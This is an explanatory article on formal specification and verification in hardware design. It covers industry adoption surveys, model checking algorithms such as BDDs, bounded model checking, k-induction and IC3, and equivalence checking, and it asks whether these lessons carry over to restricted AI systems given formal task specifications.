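# Formal specification in hardware design: why it became routine, and whether the reasons hold for restricted AI

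## What do chip makers verify formally, and how common is it?

Formal specification means stating what a system must do in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Formal verification means proving that a design meets such a specification for all inputs, or finding an input for which it does not. Most software is still released on the basis of tests, but chip makers routinely use proof in product development. Intel, IBM and AMD use it on the arithmetic inside their processors, and a simpler form of it is standard across the industry.

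### From written requirements to silicon

Architects first set out what a chip must do in a set of documents. In *Chips with Confidence*, a talk about practice at Intel, O'Leary (2016) noted that engineers can write exact specifications for arithmetic, but for most other functions they describe the intent in English text, tables, diagrams and pseudo-code. These documents may be wrong or omit a case, or the architects may change them after design work has started.

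Designers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit's registers (small storage cells) hold after each clock tick. For example, the RTL for a counter sets the register to zero if the reset signal is on and otherwise adds one to the old value. Mistakes in RTL resemble those in any program, such as a forgotten case, a count that is off by one, or two blocks that each wait for the other.

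A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a network of logic gates, and it can make mistakes. Engineers also change the netlist to save power, reach the target clock speed or add test circuitry, and any of these changes can alter what the circuit computes. Other tools then place the gates and route the wires between them, which introduces physical problems. A signal may arrive too late for the next clock tick, or it may cross between two parts of the chip that run on different clocks and change just as the receiver reads it. Finally, a factory prints the circuit onto silicon through stencils called masks. Manufacturing also adds defects, which differ from chip to chip, so no proof about the design can rule them out and factories have to test each chip.

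Mistakes cost more the later they are found. Fixing one in RTL takes an edit, but fixing one in silicon may require a respin, which means manufacturing the chip again. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* puts one set of masks for the 3-nanometre generation at tens of millions of dollars. O'Leary's scale for the cost of a bug runs from a thousand dollars to a billion. The top of that scale is plausible, given that Intel took a $475 million charge in 1995 over the Pentium division bug.

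Logic and functional flaws are the most common reason for respins. In the 2022 edition of an industry survey, summarised by the trade site SemiWiki, they ranked ahead of analogue circuitry, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield. Respondents attributed the functional flaws to design errors, changes in the specification, and specifications that were incorrect from the start. A proof does not protect against an incorrect specification, because it takes the specification as given.

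### Why simulation cannot be exhaustive

Chip makers have traditionally looked for functional flaws by simulation, which runs the design on chosen or random inputs, one run at a time. Even a 64-bit adder, one of the simplest useful circuits in a processor, has too many inputs to test this way. It adds two 64-bit numbers, so there are 2^128 possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years, and a billion testers working in parallel would still need about 10^13 years.

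The adder is an easy case because its output depends only on its present inputs. Most circuits also have memory, and every added bit of storage doubles the number of possible states, which engineers call state explosion. A block with 300 bits of storage has around 2 × 10^90 possible states, although it may never reach many of them in operation.

Simulation therefore always tests only a sample of possible cases, and the quality of that sample depends a good deal on the engineers who choose it. *FIXME* (2025), a benchmark for AI-aided verification, weighs this weakness against the drawback of formal methods, which are harder to learn and implement. In practice, teams combine simulation with formal methods.

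### Four formal techniques

Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit, such as the RTL and the netlist synthesized from it, always behave the same way. One description serves as the specification for the other, so nobody has to write a separate specification.

Model checking automatically proves or refutes a property over all of a design's reachable states. A property is a formal statement about the design's behaviour over time, such as that every request gets an answer within four ticks. If the property fails, the tool produces a counterexample, which is a concrete run that violates it. *A Framework for Formal Verification of DRAM Controllers* (2022) describes the counterexample as a timing diagram much like the ones engineers know from simulation.

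Theorem proving builds a machine-checked mathematical proof, usually with human guidance. It can establish properties that automatic tools alone cannot, such as that a large multiplier always outputs the product of its two inputs, but it requires expertise and time.

Formal apps are tools that generate a fixed kind of property from the design or a simple table and then prove it, so the user writes no properties. For example, an app can prove that every connection in a list exists on the chip, or that a block can never lock up.

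O'Leary's account of Intel shows how a large company divides the work among these methods. Equivalence checking compares versions of the RTL with each other and the RTL with circuit schematics, and he called it "widely deployed across the industry". Intel uses theorem proving, combined with an automatic method, to verify the datapaths, the parts of a chip that do arithmetic, in virtually all its processor and graphics designs. It also checks properties in the RTL of individual blocks and interfaces, which O'Leary described as bug detection. The tools for this mostly did *bounded* model checking, which looks for violations only within a limited number of clock ticks from the start. A clean result doesn't rule out violations at later ticks, so much of what the industry calls formal verification is a very thorough search for bugs rather than a proof.

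A team can also write a formal specification without proving that the design meets it. Designers write properties into the code as assertions, and the team can check these in simulation instead, where the simulator raises an alarm whenever a run violates one. O'Leary thought clear and unambiguous specifications "more valuable than gold" even without a fully formal link to the implementation. Conversely, a team that relies on equivalence checking and apps proves a great deal but may never write a formal specification of its own. It therefore matters whether people who call formal methods routine in hardware mean specification or proof.

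### How routine is it?

The best public numbers come from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells chip design and verification software, has run roughly every two years since 2007, recently through the Wilson Research Group. The survey covers IC/ASIC and FPGA projects. IC/ASIC projects (integrated circuits and application-specific integrated circuits) produce chips whose circuitry is permanently fixed at the factory. FPGA projects use field-programmable gate arrays, ready-made chips whose logic engineers set, and can later change, by loading a file.

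According to SemiWiki's summary, 35% of IC/ASIC designs in 2022 used formal property checking, meaning model checking of properties that the team wrote itself, and 32% used automatic formal apps. The overlap between these groups is unknown, so between 35% and 67% of designs used at least one of the two. SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA) was the most common assertion language, at 72%. The Open Verification Library (OVL), a collection of ready-made checkers, had 15%, and the Property Specification Language (PSL) had 9%.

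Since 72% of chip projects used SVA and 35% did property checking, at least half of the SVA users did no property checking. Presumably they ran their assertions in simulation. Writing exact statements about a design's behaviour is thus about twice as common in chip projects as trying to prove them.

Adoption of formal verification has grown slowly. Siemens' *Part 11*, on the 2012 survey, gives adoption as 19% in 2007, 29% in 2010 and about 32% in 2012 with apps included, but warns that some early respondents may have counted equivalence checking as formal verification. Siemens' *Part 9*, on the 2022 survey, reports yearly growth since 2012 of 4.2% for property checking and 6% for apps, and markedly more property checking on designs above ten million gates.

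None of these later figures include equivalence checking, the most widespread technique. Siemens (2019) pointed out that the app figures also exclude tools that check signals crossing between clocks. So "about a third" describes the more demanding kind of formal verification, in which a team must specify for itself what its design should do.

*An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* (Murphy, 2024) attributes about half of all reported use to apps. It argues that property checking on hard problems has not grown faster because it still depends on finesse, which is why successful companies keep separate teams for it. The article reports a conversation with the head of a firm that sells such expertise, so its claims call for some caution. O'Leary, who had no such commercial interest, described a related obstacle. To prove anything about one block, engineers must also describe what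 its neighbours may send it, and the work of writing those descriptions limits the uptake of formal methods.

More recent adoption shares are not public for IC/ASIC or FPGA projects, though some growth rates for 2024 are. Only registered members of Verification Academy, Siemens' training site, can open the 2024 edition of its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, and the public page of its *2026 Functional Verification Data Atlas* gives no adoption figures. *Verification is eating the schedule*, an article by the software vendor Sigasi that cites the full reports, gives 2024 growth rates of 5.8% a year for property checking and 8.7% for apps in IC/ASIC projects, and 7.5% for formal methods in FPGA projects. Current adoption shares can't be calculated from these rates without a base year and a starting share.

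Public sources don't give even the 2022 share for FPGAs. Payne (2023), in *The State of FPGA Functional Verification*, reports only that property checking was growing and that 45% used SVA, well below the IC/ASIC figure. Habit may explain part of the difference. According to Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report*, many FPGA teams do as little verification as they can before rushing to test the design on a real device in the lab. This is sensible for FPGAs because the team can try again by uploading a new file, but it would be ruinous for an IC/ASIC team that had to pay for a new set of masks each time.

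### Falling success rates, and who answered the survey

The same surveys also cover project outcomes, which have become worrying. They measure IC/ASIC projects by first-silicon success, the share whose first manufactured version was good enough for production, and FPGA projects by the share with no serious bug in production.

| Survey year | How Siemens found participants | IC/ASIC: first-silicon success | FPGA: no serious bug in production | Source |
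|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Industry lists | 32% | not given | Verification Academy |
| 2022 | Industry lists | 24% | 17% | SemiWiki, Payne |
| 2024 | Sample provider | 14.4% | 13% | Siemens, Verification Academy |
| 2026 | Sample provider | 5% | not public | Siemens |

The IC/ASIC figure stayed between 30% and 33% from 2010 to 2020, apart from a dip to 26% in 2018, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. The latest figure comes from Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, a post by Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* lists 604 participants, 320 on IC/ASIC projects and 284 on FPGA projects. It also reports that serious FPGA bugs in production had become more frequent.

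The table's second column shows why the figures don't form one continuous series. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 Siemens recruited from industry lists, including Verification Academy's own members. From 2024 a commercial sample provider supplied respondents, who had to pass screening questions about their experience. Verification Academy warns against treating results from before and after the switch as equivalent measurements of the same population. The drop from 24% to 14.4% may therefore partly reflect a change in who answered. The adoption figures for 2022 are also somewhat doubtful, since engineers who join a verification training site probably use advanced methods more than their colleagues do.

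Siemens' publications are inconsistent about when the switch happened. Verification Academy's public page for the 2024 report describes "a randomized sampling frame from multiple acquired industry lists", which is the old method. The page for the 2022 edition of its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* has nearly the same passage, including the remark about leaving out the account team's customer list, so somebody most likely copied the old text over. The methodology note is later and addresses this point directly, so its account is more reliable, though the 2024 page remains uncorrected.

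The fall from 14.4% to 5% is more reliable, because both surveys recruited in the same way. Five per cent of 320 is 16 projects. If the participants were a random sample, the margin of error on that figure would be about two and a half percentage points either way, far less than the drop. The comparison is still imperfect, because participants left some questions in the 2024 survey unanswered unusually often, and people working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest designs, made up an especially large part of the 2026 group.

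The use of formal verification rose while success fell, but the survey cannot show whether formal verification works. Foster states that it does not establish the cause of the decline. Several things changed together: processors with embedded software became nearly universal in the designs, safety and security requirements spread, and 82.8% of participants had moved AI in verification beyond the pilot stage, as Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports. A year earlier, Foster had pointed to newcomers, such as car makers and cloud companies that now design their own chips without decades of practice.

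Comparing projects that use formal methods with projects that don't does not settle whether the methods help. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* relays the 2024 finding that projects using formal and other advanced methods had fewer respins. The reason may be that their teams were better funded and more experienced. But property checking is most common on the biggest designs, which would make its benefit look smaller than it is.

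First-silicon success is a poor measure of formal verification, because a chip can need a respin over analogue circuitry or power consumption, which no RTL property covers. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* adds that a product can fail when hardware and software interact under real conditions, even if formal properties pass on every block.

Still, an industry under heavy commercial pressure has paid for exact specifications and machine-checked proofs for decades. One explanation is that circuits are unusually cheap to specify and verify, or that mistakes in them are unusually expensive. One idea for making AI safer also relies on formal specifications. A restricted AI would work only within a technical domain and receive its tasks as formal specifications, so that it needs no model of people or of itself. Someone would have to write those specifications,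 so it matters why this became affordable in hardware and whether the same reasons would hold for the tasks that people might give to a restricted AI.

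## Why can a program decide questions about a circuit, and where does it give up?

A digital circuit has a fixed number of storage bits, so it has finitely many possible states. A program can therefore check whether the circuit can ever reach a bad state by exploring states until it finds no new ones. No such procedure exists for programs with unlimited memory. The number of possible states doubles with every added bit, a problem called state explosion, so practical tools have to prove things about states without visiting them one at a time.

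### From voltages to ticks

A circuit's wires carry voltages that vary continuously, and each gate takes some picoseconds to respond to a change in its inputs. Two design choices make the circuit behave as if it had discrete states. Each gate drives its output close to either zero or the supply voltage, so once a wire has settled, engineers can treat it as 0 or 1. Registers consist of flip-flops ("flops"), which copy their input when the clock ticks and hold it until the next tick. In the lecture *Formal Verification (FV) in Chip Design*, Singhal (2025), founder of the company behind the widely used Jasper tool, writes this as q@(t+1) = d@t, meaning that the output after a tick equals the input before it. Between ticks, the gates may pass through wrong values without harm, as long as they settle before the next tick.

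A separate check, static timing analysis, establishes that signals settle before the next clock tick. A tool adds up the worst-case delays along each path from one register to the next and compares the total with the clock period. At 2 gigahertz the period is 500 picoseconds, so a path that takes 520 fails. The tool also leaves a margin, because a flip-flop needs its input to stay steady briefly before and after the tick. Model checking assumes the timing is correct, and if it isn't, its proofs don't apply to the real circuit.

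Timing analysis can't give this guarantee when a signal crosses between parts of a chip that run on unrelated clocks. If the signal changes just as the receiving flop copies it, the flop's output may hover between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time before it settles to either value. Designers usually put two flops in a row, so that the signal has a full tick to settle. This makes failures very rare, but the signal may arrive a tick early or late. If several bits cross separately, the receiver may see a mix of old and new bits. A model with perfect ticks leaves out these behaviours unless engineers add them, so crossings need their own checks.

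### A small arbiter

Within one clock domain, the verification problem consists of a set I of initial states, a relation T between each state and its possible successors one tick later, and a property P, here a condition that every reachable state should satisfy. Outside inputs can take any value, so a state usually has several successors.

Take an arbiter that lets two clients share a memory. The clients send request signals r1 and r2. The arbiter stores four bits: g1 and g2 grant access to each client, and t1 and t2 record who holds a token that changes hands at every tick. A client gets a grant if it requests while it holds the token. With a prime for the value after the next tick and ∧ for "and", the rules are:

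g1′ = r1 ∧ t1
g2′ = r2 ∧ t2
t1′ = t2
t2′ = t1

Initially t1 is 1 and the other bits are 0. The property is mutual exclusion: g1 and g2 are never both 1. Written in the order t1 t2 g1 g2, the sixteen states are:

| Kind of state | States |
|---|---|
| Reachable | 1000, 0100, 0110, 1001 |
| Unreachable, property holds | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0101, 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 |
| Unreachable, property fails | 0011, 0111, 1011, 1111 |

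The simplest algorithm generates reachable states round by round and checks each new one (Biere, 2011, *SAT-based Model-Checking*). Here it starts from state 1000. The first tick adds 0100 and 0110, the second adds 1001, and the third adds no new states, so the search is complete. No bad state has appeared, so the property holds for request sequences of any length.

Now suppose a designer wants client 1 to keep the token as long as it is requesting, and changes the rule for t1 to t1′ = t2 ∨ (t1 ∧ r1), where ∨ means "or". The designer forgets to stop the token from also passing to client 2. A model checker finds this counterexample:

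| Tick | Requests r1 r2 | Token t1 t2 | Grants g1 g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 | 1 0 | 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 0 |
| 2 | any | 1 1 | 1 1 |

Client 1 requests and keeps the token, but client 2 receives one as well. Both then request and both get access.

### Decidable, but hard

The search has to end because a circuit with n bits of storage has at most 2^n states. A program with unbounded memory may keep reaching new states forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Deciding whether a program can reach a bad state is just as hard, since any program can be rewritten to enter a bad state exactly when it would have stopped. People still prove particular programs correct, but no tool can settle the question for every program. A real computer's memory is finite too, but that helps little in practice because a gigabyte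 of memory has more than 2^8,000,000,000 states.

Questions about circuits are also hard to decide in the worst case. Singhal, Adnan Aziz and Robert Brayton proved in 1993 that deciding reachability is PSPACE-complete in the size of the design's description, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

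A program that visits a billion states a second needs 18 minutes to visit every state of a circuit with 40 bits of storage, 37 years for 60 bits, and 38 million years for 80. But the number of bits is a poor guide to how difficult a particular circuit is. An arbiter of the same design with 32 clients has 64 bits of storage and 1.8 × 10^19 possible states, but it can reach only 64 of them. A 64-bit counter has the same number of possible states and reaches them all. Tools therefore do well when they find a short description of the states that matter, and several ways of looking for one have come into use since the 1980s.

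### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a set of states as a flowchart of yes/no tests on single bits, always in the same order. The program merges identical parts of the flowchart and leaves out tests that make no difference. The diagram for the arbiter's reachable states tests t1 first. If t1 is 1, then t2 and g1 must be 0 and g2 doesn't matter. If t1 is 0, then t2 must be 1 and g2 must be 0. The diagram needs only five tests to replace a table of sixteen rows.

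With a fixed order of tests, each set has exactly one diagram. The search can compute the successors of a whole set at once, and it is finished when the diagram stops changing. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, reports that by 1999 this approach could handle more than 10^20 states, in designs with hundreds of state bits. On larger designs, the diagrams outgrew the available memory. Finding a good order of tests often took a long time or manual work, and for many designs no good order exists.

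Bryant acknowledged in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* that some functions need diagrams of exponential size, though many that occur in practice don't. An adder's diagram stays small if it tests the two numbers' bits in pairs from the lowest up, because it only has to keep track of the carry between pairs. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so no order keeps related bits together, and halfway through, the diagram has to distinguish exponentially many partial results. As Beame and Liew (2019) recount, Bryant proved in 1991 that even the middle bit of the product alone requires a diagram whose size is exponential in the width of the numbers. Teams that verify multipliers therefore need other methods, such as symbolic simulation combined with theorem proving.

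### Bounded model checking

In 1999 Biere and colleagues proposed looking for a counterexample of limited length directly instead of computing the reachable states. Their method writes out k ticks of the circuit's behaviour as one logical formula, with a separate copy of the state bits for each moment. With ¬ for "not", the formula for a property like mutual exclusion is:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ T(s₁,s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

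The formula is true when s₀ is an initial state, each later state follows from the one before, and at least one state violates the property. The tool passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of the unknown bits that make a formula true. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample. If none exist, the circuit cannot violate the property within k ticks, and the tool tries a larger k.

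For the faulty arbiter, the formula with k = 1 has no solution. With k = 2 it has sixteen unknown bits, and the solver returns the run in the table above. Twelve of the bits describe the three states, four bits each, and the other four describe the two requests at each of the two ticks. Since the tool raises k one step at a time, the first counterexample it finds is the shortest, which makes it easier to understand.

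For the correct arbiter, the solver finds nothing at any k, so the tool could go on forever. The method becomes complete if we work out how long the circuit can run without repeating a state. For the correct arbiter, that is at most three ticks, so a clean search up to k = 3 is a full proof. *Verifying Reachability Properties with 𝑘-induction* (2024), a set of lecture slides from TU Graz, notes the drawback that the required k can be very large. A 64-bit register that can load any value can reach all its states within one tick, but it can also pass through all 2^64 of them before repeating one.

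### k-induction

A proof by induction avoids this dependence on length. In the ordinary form, the tool checks that P holds in every initial state and that every successor of a state satisfying P also satisfies P. If both checks succeed, P always holds.

The arbiter passes the check on initial states but fails the check on successors. The state 1100, with two tokens and no grants, satisfies mutual exclusion, but if both clients request, its successor is 1111, which violates it. The arbiter can never reach 1100, but the check covers every state that satisfies P. Real designs often fail in the same way, because the property is true but too weak to pass the second check.

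Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, developed stronger forms of induction for this purpose. In k-induction, the base is a bounded check that no violation occurs in the first k states of any run:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂,sₖ₋₁) implies P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁)

The step is to show that k good states in a row, starting anywhere, always lead to another good state:

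P(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) implies P(sₖ)

Requiring a longer run of good states rules out many unreachable starting points, but not 1100. If nobody requests, the arbiter could stay in that state for any number of ticks and fail afterwards, so the step fails for every k. Requiring all the states in the run to differ solves this. Only three good states have two tokens, so the longest misleading run is 1100, 1110, 1101 and then 1111. With k = 4, no misleading run exists and the proof succeeds.

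K-induction is complete for any finite circuit if the states along a path are required to be different. But *Understanding IC3* notes that the k it needs is sometimes small and can be prohibitively large.

### IC3

An engineer who saw the state 1100 would notice that two tokens can never exist at once and prove that, instead of trying longer runs. They would then use this fact to prove mutual exclusion. Aaron Bradley's algorithm IC3, published in 2011 and also known as property directed reachability (PDR), automates this approach.

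IC3 keeps a series of sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ contains the initial states, and each Fᵢ contains at least every state that the circuit can reach within i ticks. The sets may be too large, and IC3 makes them smaller as it learns. It works as follows:

1. IC3 searches the last set for a state with a bad successor. If it finds one, such as 1100, it tries to prove that the circuit can't get there in that many ticks.
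2. If it succeeds, it generalises the result. The fact it has learned is "not (t1 = 1 and t2 = 1 and g1 = 0 and g2 = 0)". IC3 drops as many of the four conditions as it can while the statement still holds initially and survives a tick. "Not (t1 = 1 and t2 = 1)" remains, and this excludes four states instead of one.
3. If it fails because some predecessor leads to the state, IC3 turns to that predecessor. If this chain leads back to an initial state, the property is false and the chain gives the counterexample.
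4. When no state in the last set has a bad successor, IC3 adds a new set and carries forward every learned fact that still holds a tick later. If two neighbouring sets become equal, the circuit can never leave them, and the property is proved.

For the arbiter, IC3 needs to learn only one fact. That fact and mutual exclusion together allow nine states, five more than the arbiter can reach, but none of the nine leads to a bad state. IC3 can be fast because it can use a set larger than the exact reachable set, as long as the larger set is closed under T and free of violations. Its formulas also stay small because each covers only one tick. Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* that the solver typically answers each formula within milliseconds.

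With 32 clients, the argument is less direct. "Clients 3 and 4 never both hold a token" is true because clients 2 and 3 didn't both hold one a tick earlier, and so on around the ring. Knowing just one of these facts at one tick doesn't guarantee that it holds at the next, but knowing all of them guarantees that they all still hold. This is why Bradley designed IC3 to carry groups of facts forward together. For the 32-client arbiter, 496 facts, one for each pair of clients, are enough to cover 1.8 × 10^19 states.

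IC3 performs poorly when no short list of facts of this form exists. Bradley concedes that it is often worse than bounded model checking at finding bugs quickly, though in industrial use it has found bugs deep in a design that other formal methods missed.

### What the best tools can solve

The Hardware Model Checking Competition gives a rough idea of how far these algorithms reach. Entrants, mostly from universities, get an hour on a machine with 16 cores and 120 gigabytes of memory for each benchmark, which consists of one design and one property. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, report these results for the best tool in each track:

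| Track in 2025 | Benchmarks | Best tool | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, single bits | 330 | rIC3 | 274 |
| Safety, words of many bits | 330 | rIC3 | 267 |
| Safety, words and memories | 310 | Pono | 165 |
| Liveness, single bits | 264 | nuXmv | 220 |

Safety properties state that something bad never happens, and liveness properties that something good eventually does. Of the 274 safety benchmarks that rIC3 solved at the level of single bits, 175 were proofs and 99 were counterexamples. In 2024 it had solved 248 of 319, according to HWMCC (2024), the competition's website. The change from 78% to 83% does not measure progress, because the organisers select different benchmarks each time. In 2025 they first removed 5,412 of their 20,532 candidates because every entrant could solve them within ten seconds. Designs with memories remain much harder, and the best tool solved about half of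 them.

These result tables don't list circuit sizes, so it's hard to infer from the scores which real chips the tools could handle. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed the 2024 benchmarks in *EvolveGen* and found that solving time rises with the number of gates and that most benchmarks were either trivial or intractable. When they ran the tool Pono, it usually either finished within 100 seconds or didn't finish within an hour. If industrial designs behave similarly, a proof that has run for ten minutes probably won't finish in the next fifty. The benchmarks may not represent industrial designs, though, because only about 67% of recent ones come with synthesizable RTL and many originated in software or protocol verification.

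No single algorithm is best on every problem. The competition version of rIC3 runs sixteen searches in parallel, eleven with variants of IC3, four with bounded model checking and one with k-induction. In a comparison of single engines on 840 benchmarks, Su and colleagues found that rIC3's IC3 engine solved 606. The tools Avy and AVR solved far fewer, but these included 29 and 22, respectively, that no other engine solved. rIC3 breaks every number into single bits, which its creators acknowledge makes it relatively inefficient on arithmetic.

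Researchers also use language models to suggest useful facts to IC3-style tools. In *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026), one such tool took 13.5 seconds on a benchmark that took Pono 27 seconds and AVR 2,084. On a small processor core, the guided tool was slower than AVR, taking 5.3 seconds to AVR's 0.7. If the tool checks each suggested fact like any other, a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

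Model checkers have bugs, so in most tracks the competition now requires evidence for answers. The evidence for a counterexample is a run that a simulator can replay. In the single-bit safety track, a tool must also supply a certificate for each proof, and a separate program checks the certificate. For the arbiter, the certificate could be "never two tokens and never two grants", because anyone can check that this holds initially, still holds after each tick and implies the property. In 2025, 23 of 833 single-bit counterexamples and 9 of 992 proofs failed these checks. Checking took 33 hours in total, compared with 900 hours for finding the answers.

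### How engineers shrink the problem

All the tools combined left 86 of the 594 single-bit benchmarks and 171 of the 640 others unsolved. When a tool runs out of time on a property, the engineer can often change the problem.

The easiest reduction is automatic and doesn't change whether the property holds. A tool traces back from the property to find every bit that can influence it, called the property's cone of influence, and deletes the rest. For example, adding a 32-bit counter to the arbiter to collect statistics on grants multiplies the number of states by about four billion. But the counter affects neither tokens nor grants, so the tool removes it and the proof takes no longer than before.

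Abstraction goes further and replaces part of the design with something simpler that allows at least the same behaviour. The simplest version is a cut-point, where the engineer disconnects a wire and lets the tool choose its value freely at every tick. If the property holds for the cut design, it also holds for the original, because the cut design allows everything the original can do. But the tool may find a counterexample that the original can't produce. If the engineer cuts the wire that carries t1, the tool will give both clients a token, and the engineer has to restore some of the missing logic.

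Singhal describes a cleverer abstraction for a unit that handles a processor's reads and writes to memory. The unit labels each request with one of 256 tags and keeps the unused tags in a linked list. A tool has to look 256 ticks ahead to reach the case where the tags run out. To avoid this, the engineer replaces the list with a two-state model that tracks only whether the list holds one particular tag, say number 79. The modelled list can't be empty while it holds tag 79 and can't hand out tag 79 when it doesn't hold it, but is otherwise free to behave in any way. The engineer then proves separately that the real list obeys these rules, which is manageable because the list alone is tiny. If the design treats all tags alike, a result for tag 79 also holds for the others.

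Teams divide a design into blocks and prove each one separately, under assumptions about what its neighbours send it. They then prove that the neighbours satisfy those assumptions. A careless assumption can hide a bug. If a team assumes that the two clients never request at the same tick, the faulty arbiter passes, because a double grant requires simultaneous requests. The proof is valid, but it doesn't apply if the real clients do request simultaneously.

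### Accepting a bounded proof

If none of this produces a full proof, the tool reports that it found no violation up to some number of ticks, and the team has to decide whether that is enough. This result is much stronger than simulation because it covers every possible sequence of requests up to that limit. For fifty ticks of the arbiter, there are 4^50 sequences, or about 10^30. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Fundamentals Remain Non-Negotiable In The New Verification Revolution*, an article promoting Siemens' formal tools, makes the same comparison.

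But a bounded proof doesn't cover any tick past its bound. Suppose the designer adds an 8-bit counter that restores the token every 256 ticks in case it gets lost, but the code mistakenly gives a token to both clients. The first double grant can occur at tick 257, so searches to 50 and 200 ticks both miss the bug. A tool could search far enough on a circuit this small, but on a large one each extra tick can add a lot of run time. In Singhal's illustration, going from 36 ticks to 37 doubles the run time from two hours to four.

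A bounded check also can't establish that something eventually happens. A client that has waited fifty ticks for a grant may get one on the fifty-first. To show that it never will, a tool has to find a run that returns to an earlier state, so that the wait can repeat forever.

Singhal argues that a bounded proof can be as good as a full one if the team knows how deep it has to go. Engineers estimate the required depth from how long data takes to pass through the block, how many ticks its queues take to fill and empty, and how deep the known bugs were. They also plant bugs to see whether the search catches them. This is sensible, and abstractions such as the two-state tag list let the search reach deep cases. But the required depth is still an estimate, and engineers who overlook a counter like the one in the arbiter will set it too low.

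## How is one version of a design proved equal to another?

Someone had to write down the mutual exclusion property before it could be proved for the arbiter. Equivalence checking needs no such property, because it compares two versions of a design. Chip makers often need this comparison, since a circuit goes through many versions before it is manufactured.

### Where the versions come from

After synthesis, another tool alters nearly every flip-flop in the netlist, linking them into long chains that factory testers can load and read. Late in a project, engineers who find a bug often patch a few gates by hand, because synthesizing the block again would disrupt a finished layout. They also fix the bug in the RTL, and then have to show that the patched netlist matches the corrected RTL.

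The RTL also keeps changing. In *Formal Hardware Verification*, a talk about practice at Intel, Seger (2015) described 3.5 million lines of RTL, of which designers changed 250,000 in one week.

Any of these steps can go wrong, including the automatic ones. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) reports 18 valid bugs in FPGA synthesis and simulation tools, all found within three months. One crashed AMD's tool Vivado, which an engineer would notice. Another made the open-source tool Yosys produce a netlist that behaved differently from its source, which an engineer could miss.

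### Comparing circuits register by register

The basic method, combinational equivalence checking, works when both versions have the same registers:

1. The tool pairs each register with its counterpart in the other version, usually by name.
2. It cuts both circuits at the registers. It treats each register's stored value as an input to the remaining logic and each register's next value as an output. This logic has no memory.
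3. It feeds both circuits the same inputs and connects each pair of outputs to an XOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. An OR gate combines the results into a single flag. Engineers call the joined circuit a miter.
4. A SAT solver looks for inputs that raise the flag. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. If none exist, the versions are equivalent.

This covers runs of any length, because if the paired registers hold equal values now and the logic between them matches, they will hold equal values after the next tick and every later one. The tool doesn't have to explore the reachable states, which is why the method works on designs far too large for model checking.

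For example, a full adder adds two bits, a and b, and a carry c from the position to the right. The new carry should be 1 when at least two of the three are 1. Suppose the RTL computes it as (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ∨ b)). The adder already uses a ⊕ b (a XOR b) to compute its sum bit, so the synthesis tool reuses a ⊕ b for the carry and builds (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ⊕ b)).

| a b c | a ∧ b | c ∧ (a ∨ b) | RTL carry | c ∧ (a ⊕ b) | Netlist carry | Flag |
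|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The flag is 0 in every row, so the two forms are equivalent. In the last row their intermediate values differ, but a ∧ b is 1, so both carries are 1. Suppose a faulty tool keeps the RTL's two terms but joins them with XOR instead of OR. When all three inputs are 1, both terms are 1, so XOR gives 0 where OR gives 1, and the flag becomes 1.

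As with induction, cutting at the registers lets the solver choose register values that the circuit can never reach. In the correct arbiter, exactly one client holds the token, so an engineer could safely replace t2 by ¬t1 in the rule for g2. But the solver can set both token bits to 1, in which case the two versions disagree. The engineer has to add the constraint that t1 and t2 always differ. A false constraint could hide a real bug, so *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking* recommends proving such constraints separately with a model checker.

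### Matching points inside the circuit

The last carry of a 64-bit adder depends on 129 inputs, so its truth table would have about 7 × 10^38 rows. But if both versions pass the carry from each position to the next, the tool can compare them one position at a time. Once it has proved with an eight-row table that the first carries match, it merges them into a single wire. The second carry then depends on that wire and two new bits, so its table also has eight rows. Checking all 64 carries this way takes 512 rows.

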